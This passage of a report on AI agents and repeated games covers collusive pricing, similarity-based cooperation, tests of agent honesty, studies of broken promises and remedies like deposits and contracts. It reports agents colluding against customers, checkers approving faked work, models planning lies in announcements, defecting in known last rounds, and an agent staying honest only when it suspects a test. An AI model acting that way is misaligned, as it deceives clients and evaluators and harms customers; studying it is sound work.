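Threats probably did not keep these prices up. After the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to 18%. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The sellers may have held prices steady out of habit, in which case making them less patient might not bring prices down.

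### Cooperation between similar models

Mixed markets were slightly less collusive than single-model markets on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Lee's agents didn't know which models their rivals used, though, and agents that know they are alike may have another reason to cooperate, even in a single round.

If two firms nearly always make the same choice, one that decides to undercut can expect its rival to do so too. Suppose that when a firm switches from a high bid to a low one, the rival makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps bidding high. Undercutting is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, which is less than 3 if b is more than 1/2. The threshold for patience is the same, because b takes the place of δ in the grim trigger formula.

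The reasoning is controversial. Evidential decision theory allows a player to treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, but causal decision theory doesn't, because one firm's bid doesn't cause the other's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player. Without any mention of similarity, the newer models almost always defected. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

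The models mostly explained their cooperation as the best choice for themselves, but they often gave little weight to where the similarity score came from. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the researchers said the score came from coin tosses or dice. DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An agent could therefore win cooperation by making up a similarity score.

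Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties. This collusion could survive even if the client chooses checkers at random to break it up. If all ten checkers run on the same model as the worker, each might approve the worker's faked jobs the first time they meet, even with no future payments at stake. The client would do better to include checkers that respond differently when tested on the same faked jobs.

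### Who pays, and what they can do about it

Anyone planning to rely on repeated dealings should first identify who is harmed by the conduct those dealings reward, and ask whether that party can observe and punish it.

| Conduct | Who pays | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent openly fakes every second job | The client | The faked reports | Hire another agent |
| The checker approves faked work | The client | Only the approvals | Plant faked jobs, change checkers |
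| Construction firms bid high | The city | The bids, but not the firms' costs | Invite new bidders |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | Customers | The price, but not the competitive price | Buy elsewhere or not at all |

Customers are in the weakest position. In Lee's market, about 2% of them buy nothing at the competitive price and 24% at the monopoly price, but those who leave can't tell whether the sellers colluded. Switching sellers doesn't help if every seller charges the same. There are also signs of collusion outside the laboratory. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee, margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

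A customer's own AI agent might not help either. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without agreeing to do so.

When the party that pays can't punish the conduct, someone else has to. Regulators can punish it, but competition law generally requires an agreement, and pricing agents can keep prices high without one. Telling the agents not to collude may not be enough. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that this instruction didn't reduce collusion between language models, but outside enforcement did.

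Limiting what the colluding parties know about each other also helps, as unequal access to past prices did in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. This needn't conflict with keeping good records, because clients and sellers need different information. A platform can show clients how each agent treated its earlier clients without showing the agents what their rivals charge. The city can give its auditors every bid while withholding the losing bids from the other firms.

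## Test the agent and compare repetition with enforceable terms

The thresholds above predict what an agent will do if it follows its incentives. Experiments can test whether a particular agent does. If it doesn't, or if its δ is too low, the client needs enforceable terms.

### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the payoffs and computes the threshold, which is 1/2 for the hiring game. Scripting the client helps because the agent's best choice is clear only if the client's strategy is fixed. In the baseline, the scripted client plays grim trigger and catches every cheat. Each job has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the instructions weight later payoffs the same as present ones, so δ is 0.9.

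The tester then changes one factor at a time, with one setting on each side of the dividing line:

| Factor | Honesty pays | Cheating pays | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another job | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the client catches a cheat | 30% | 3% | 11% |
| Rounds before the client reacts | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Gain from cheating on one unusual job | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| End of the dealings | No known end | "This is the last job" | |
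| A new client for every job | Sees the agent's record | Sees no record | |

Testing only at 70% and 90% would reveal little about the agent's motives, because honesty is the more profitable strategy at both. The first tests should also use settings well away from the threshold, because even people who understand the game cooperate unreliably just above it.

The effect of an announced end should be tested separately from the effect of game length, because a game with a fixed length may also be shorter. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does this with a design adapted from an experiment on people. It pairs games that have a 0, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of continuing after each round with games fixed at one, two or four rounds, respectively. The expected length is the same within each pair, so a difference in cooperation would come from knowing when the game ends.

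Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold at 1/2, so it should not change the agent's behaviour. Neither should translating the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scaled the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and also translated the game. Models that incurred lower penalties in English often incurred higher ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa. If translation changes an agent's honesty as much as a change in δ does, the tester can't conclude much from the effect of δ.

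A harder test changes two factors together. Suppose the client catches 18% of cheats. That is enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9, where the minimum is 11%, but not at δ = 0.8, where it is 25%. An agent that weighs its incentives should be honest at 0.9 and cheat at 0.8. An agent that has only learned to cheat when detection sounds unlikely would cheat at both.

The tester should run these tests twice, once with an instruction to maximise the agent's own payoff and once with ordinary job instructions. The first run shows whether the agent can work out which choices earn it the most, and the second is closer to how it will behave at work. *CoopEval* used only the first kind of instruction.

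### Reading the results

If the agent is honest in the left-hand settings and cheats in the right-hand ones for most of the factors, incentives probably drive its conduct. This pattern on only one factor is weak evidence. Defecting in an announced last round, for example, is a standard textbook lesson that a model could repeat without weighing its incentives.

An agent that is honest in every test is better for the client, but the client shouldn't attribute this to the threat of losing future work. The agent may be honest by disposition, may have misunderstood the payoffs, or may suspect it is being tested. The client can rule out a misunderstanding by separately asking the agent to calculate what cheating would earn. If an agent cheats in every test, a longer relationship won't help, so the client needs a different remedy.

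An agent can also become more forgiving when it has less to gain from future cooperation. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. When the chance rose from 10% to 25%, Google's Gemini became less forgiving. After a partner had exploited it, it went back to cooperating 1.7% of the time, down from 3.4%. At 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%. A client could use the prospect of more work to influence Gemini, but not OpenAI's model.

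How much a clean result shows depends on the number of runs. An agent that cheats 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without cheating. Ten clean runs provide almost no evidence about rare cheating, which may be the only kind a client has to worry about with a good agent.

### Models differ most in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In games where players could cooperate, average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest models faced only scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played each other, so some of the gap may be due to the difference in opponents.

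Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions said so. These are three models' rates of cooperation:

| Model | First round | Up to the ninth round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Declines gradually | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | Stays above 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the strategic type in Kreps and colleagues' model, a player who cooperates while a good reputation is useful and then defects. A client who hired it for ten jobs could get good work on only the first nine, so the client should avoid telling it which job is the last.

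Claude cooperated in 57% of its final choices, when it had nothing further to gain. Its written reasoning still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, which is consistent with a disposition to cooperate, though Affonso notes that it might instead have failed to apply backward induction. Many of the other 43% may have been retaliation rather than opportunism, since Claude cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and under 5% after a partner had defected.

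Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, which is the opposite of reciprocity. An agent like this would not respond as intended to either grim trigger or kindness.

These habits don't carry over reliably from one version to the next, so a client has to repeat the test after every update. Cooperation fell from 50% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8% to 57% over several generations of Google's Flash models. These shifts are large, but small differences between the strongest models mean little because Affonso ran each of them only once in each combination of game and opponent.

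### Promises that models make and break

A client will usually have an agent's promise as well as its record. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep promises they choose to make. In each round, every agent privately planned an action, publicly announced one, and then acted. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness. The researchers put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five and used six games, for 126 combinations of game and group. They ran each combination 20 times, for ten rounds each time.

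When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%. No model was honest or dishonest throughout. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made, but did so 62% of the time in a game where one player had to volunteer to bear a cost. The changes over time also differed:

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
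|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, public goods | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a fishery | 95% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering | 10% | 36% | 33% |

The payoffs suggest that agents that lied less did not always cooperate more. In the public goods game, each agent had 5 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared pool. GPT-5.2 stopped promising to contribute, and its average payoff in the last round implies that it was contributing almost nothing. Claude improved in that game, and its payoffs imply an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens by the end. But in the restaurant game, it kept ordering the expensive dish at everyone's expense and only became more open about it.

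A broken promise can also be harmless. In the restaurant game, Llama's agents broke their word 98% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They still earned 2.99 each, almost the full 3.00 available from cooperation. GPT-5.2's agents broke their word about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. Tests of an agent should therefore record how much harm its broken promises cause as well as how often it breaks them.

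In the cases with the most broken announcements, the agent had planned over 90% of them, writing privately beforehand that it would announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned less than 5% of its broken announcements. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and they warn against treating any of these rates as estimates for deployed systems.

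Another problem arose in mixed groups, where one Llama agent playing the restaurant game with four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama acted as if announcements were commitments, while Claude acted as if they were not binding. The gap in earnings began in the first round and lasted all ten. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing the others, made its results slightly worse. A buyer's agent that has dealt only with copies of itself might be just as unprepared for someone else's agent.

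These experiments provide little evidence about whether the prospect of future business keeps an agent from defecting. The instructions gave neither the number of rounds nor the chance of another one, so the agents couldn't have calculated the threshold at which defection stops being worthwhile.

### People and an AI agent that rarely defects first

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Participants knew when their partner was an AI. Anwar and Georgalos stated the chance of another round, which was 80%. The threshold with their payoffs was 35%.

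Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85%. Cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria here, so a conversation can help the players settle on the better one. The researchers ran the games without chat at a different university from the games with AI chat, which could affect the comparison, though they don't expect it to.

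The AI was the steadier partner. It opened with cooperation about 90% of the time or more. When cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. After a human defected, the AI retaliated for longer than people did.

When people and the AI offered to cooperate as long as the other did, they followed through in 94–98% of cases, but they carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats comes from games where players chatted before every round, so an offender could ask for forgiveness. Farrell and Maskin's worry about renegotiation seems well founded here, which is another reason to make bans automatic.

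The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 cooperated because it expected more rounds, since the chance of another round never changed. To find out, researchers would need to have GPT-5.2 play the same game with a 20% chance of another round, which is below the threshold.

### Why a pass may not carry over to real stakes

An experimenter can award an agent 5 points for cheating, but the agent's actual payoffs are whatever its training has taught it to pursue, and those may have little to do with points. A model could therefore follow the incentives perfectly in a test and ignore a client's threats on the job, or the reverse.

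The agent may also benefit from passing a test. Suppose cheating would gain it 30 and lose it one client worth 18, so it does better by cheating. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the job is a test, and that failing would lose it ten such clients, the expected loss from cheating is at least 90. It therefore stays honest in the test and cheats when it is sure that a job is real. Making a test look realistic helps only if the agent never becomes sure of this.

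Tests also give the agent information that a real client wouldn't, such as that the client catches 18% of cheats. On a real job, the agent has to estimate that figure, and a wrong estimate can change its choice even if its reasoning is sound. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and personality instructions but didn't run those tests at scale, so it is unclear how much the models' habits depend on the games being described plainly.

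The length of the test also matters, because the decline described in *The Memory Curse* took far more than ten rounds to appear in some cases. After an agent passes in the laboratory, a sensible next step is a period of real work with small payoffs, real checks and a record of every job, although this still tests only small temptations to defect.

### Repetition against contracts and mediators

If the agent fails the test, or passes it but has too little future business to lose, the client can change the rules of the single round. *CoopEval* compared several ways of doing this with repetition. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game under these arrangements:

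- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round. In one version they saw the partner's recent games, and in a fuller version they also saw those of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator.** Players could let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone could read in advance.
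- **Contract.** Players could agree on payments to each other that depended on what each of them did.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use. Each model could still reject the winning contract or choose not to delegate to the winning mediator.

The scores below put every game on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates:

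| Arrangement | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

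Contracts did best on average, but repetition did better in the trust game, which is the closest of the four games to hiring. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more, and only the other can gain by betraying the first. Repetition recovered 89% of the possible gain and contracts 78%. Contracts fell short partly because of how they were drafted. Those written by five of the six models made cooperation stable only 50–67% of the time.

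δ was 0.8, above the threshold in every game, but how far above didn't explain where repetition worked well. The trust game has the highest threshold, 0.625 for the player who can betray, and the traveller's dilemma has the lowest, 0.25, yet repetition worked far better in the trust game. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, several models defected in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to.

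### What the continuation chance did and didn't change

The researchers also ran the prisoner's dilemma with continuation chances of 0.7 and 0.9:

| Arrangement | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Reputation | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The flat scores for repetition fit the theory, because grim trigger can support cooperation at all three settings. The threshold in this game is 0.5, and cooperation is risk-dominant from about 0.67. The scores therefore don't show that the models ignore the future. Testing that would have required a setting below the threshold, such as 0.3.

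The reputation scores are harder to reconcile with the theory, because a greater chance of future rounds should make a good record more valuable. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. Every game lasted a fixed 15 rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight to reflect the chance of never reaching them. The first round made up about 30% of the score at a continuation chance of 0.7 and a little over 10% at 0.9. Models also cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had just cooperated. If cooperation fell after the first round, a lower continuation chance would raise the score even if the models played identically.

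That wouldn't explain why fuller records did worse than simple ones, even though the fuller records show whether a defection was a punishment. The models may have had trouble using the extra history, as people often do.

### What happens when success spreads

The averages weight all six models equally, but users would probably move to the models that earn more. *CoopEval* simulated this shift over 1,000 steps, gradually making models with higher payoffs more common. With no arrangement in place, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated in that setting, became less common. Under repetition the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and under mediators and contracts it rose to 1.00. *CoopEval* did not include a comparable calculation for reputation.

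Under the right rules, competition rewarded the cooperative models. This is encouraging, because competition among agents is often a reason to expect worse behaviour. But the simulation included only the same six models and used payoffs the researchers had already measured from three runs of each combination. None of the models could learn a new way to exploit the others. A new model that could might spread instead of the cooperative ones.

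Contracts also moved payoffs between the players. In the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1.00 it would have earned if no one had contributed. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.50 from full cooperation. The estimates are rough, but a contract can raise the total payoff and still leave one player worse off than with no deal.

The laboratory setup also made contracts look better than they would in practice, because software observed every action and made every payment without delay or expense. Repetition is useful mainly where nobody can monitor actions and make payments this way.

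### A deposit for an impatient agent

In the hiring game at δ = 0.3, well below the threshold of 1/2, cheating gains the agent 2. Even if the client catches every cheat and never hires the agent again, the agent loses future work worth 0.3/0.7 × 2, or about 0.86, so cheating still leaves it about 1.14 better off.

A deposit can make honesty more profitable than defection. The agent puts down money before each job and gets it back at the end of the round if the work was honest. Any deposit of at least 1.14 is enough, and a deposit of 2 is enough even if the agent will never see the client again.

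If the client catches only a share q of cheats and never wrongly flags honest work, the smallest deposit is 2/q − 2δ/(1 − δ), or nothing when this is negative:

| Discount factor (δ) | Every cheat caught | Half caught | One in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single job) | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 3.14 | 19.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Future business and deposits can therefore together deter cheating. For an agent with δ = 0.9 whose client catches 10% of cheats, future business alone is not quite enough, because the earlier test requires 11%. Adding a deposit of 2 makes up the shortfall.

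The deposit scheme can fail if the client returns each deposit one round late. An agent that keeps working then gets the old deposit back just as it has to pay the new one, so it never has the money to use. If its δ is 0.3 because it is impatient, no deposit will make it honest. It takes the job and cheats if the deposit is below 4, and turns the job down if the deposit is above 4. If δ is 0.3 only because the client is likely to leave, the delay does no harm, since a patient agent values money it will get back next round as much as money today.

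Deposits work better than dismissal when the checker is poor. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 15% of cheats and 10% of honest jobs, and dismissal at the first flag couldn't deter cheating, however patient the agent was. For a single job, a deposit of 40 would deter cheating even with this checker. An honest agent would forfeit 4 on average, but the client would receive that money and could pay 4 more for the job, so neither side would lose on average. The loss from a suspension can't be returned this way, because the work is never done. However, it is hard to find an agent that has 40 to put down for a job that earns it 3.

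### What each remedy needs in order to work

| Remedy | How it would work in the hiring game | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The agent pays the client 2 if it cheats | Proof of cheating, money to pay with, someone to enforce payment |
| Mediator | Software hires the agent and runs the tests if both sides hand over control | Control of the work itself, a plan both sides can read |
| Deposit | The agent puts down 1.14 or more before the job | Money in advance, a prompt and neutral decision |
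| Liability | The agent's operator pays for the client's loss | An operator the client can identify, with assets a court can reach |

The main difference between a contract and a deposit is when the money moves. If a court would enforce the contract's payment only half the time, the payment has to be 4 instead of 2. An agent can sign for itself only if the law lets it own property and be sued, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Otherwise its operator has to sign. Both sides should agree to the terms before they bind anyone. *CoopEval* cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player offers unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

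Mediators work at any δ because neither side gains by staying out. If the client hands its decision to the mediator and the agent doesn't, the mediator refuses to hire and each side earns 1 instead of 3. It is hard to give the mediator enough control. Navigation software can route every driver who follows it, but a mediator for software testing has to run the tests itself or prevent the agent from skipping them. A mediator that can only recommend honest work doesn't help, because the agent still gains by ignoring it.

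A deposit shifts the temptation to cheat from the agent to the client, which could accept honest work, declare it fake and keep the 1.14. If the agent would then never work for it again, the client would lose 2 in every later round, so it has reason to be fair only if its own δ is at least 0.36. A client that hires each agent only once has no such reason. An evaluator like the one in ERC-8183, the proposed payment standard, could decide what happens to the deposit instead, but someone would have to check the evaluator, because it could accept a share of the money from either side.

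Liability helps most when the operator is more patient than the agent. Suppose a court takes two years to order payment. The software-testing agent, with a monthly δ of 0.85, would value that loss today at 2% of its size. An operator with an annual δ of 0.95 would value it at 90%. The threat has little direct effect on the agent, but it gives the operator a reason to test the agent, limit its access and withdraw it if it cheats. The threat stops growing once the possible damage exceeds what the operator owns. An operator with assets of 50 loses no more from damage of 5,000 than from damage of 50, unless the client requires it to carry insurance.
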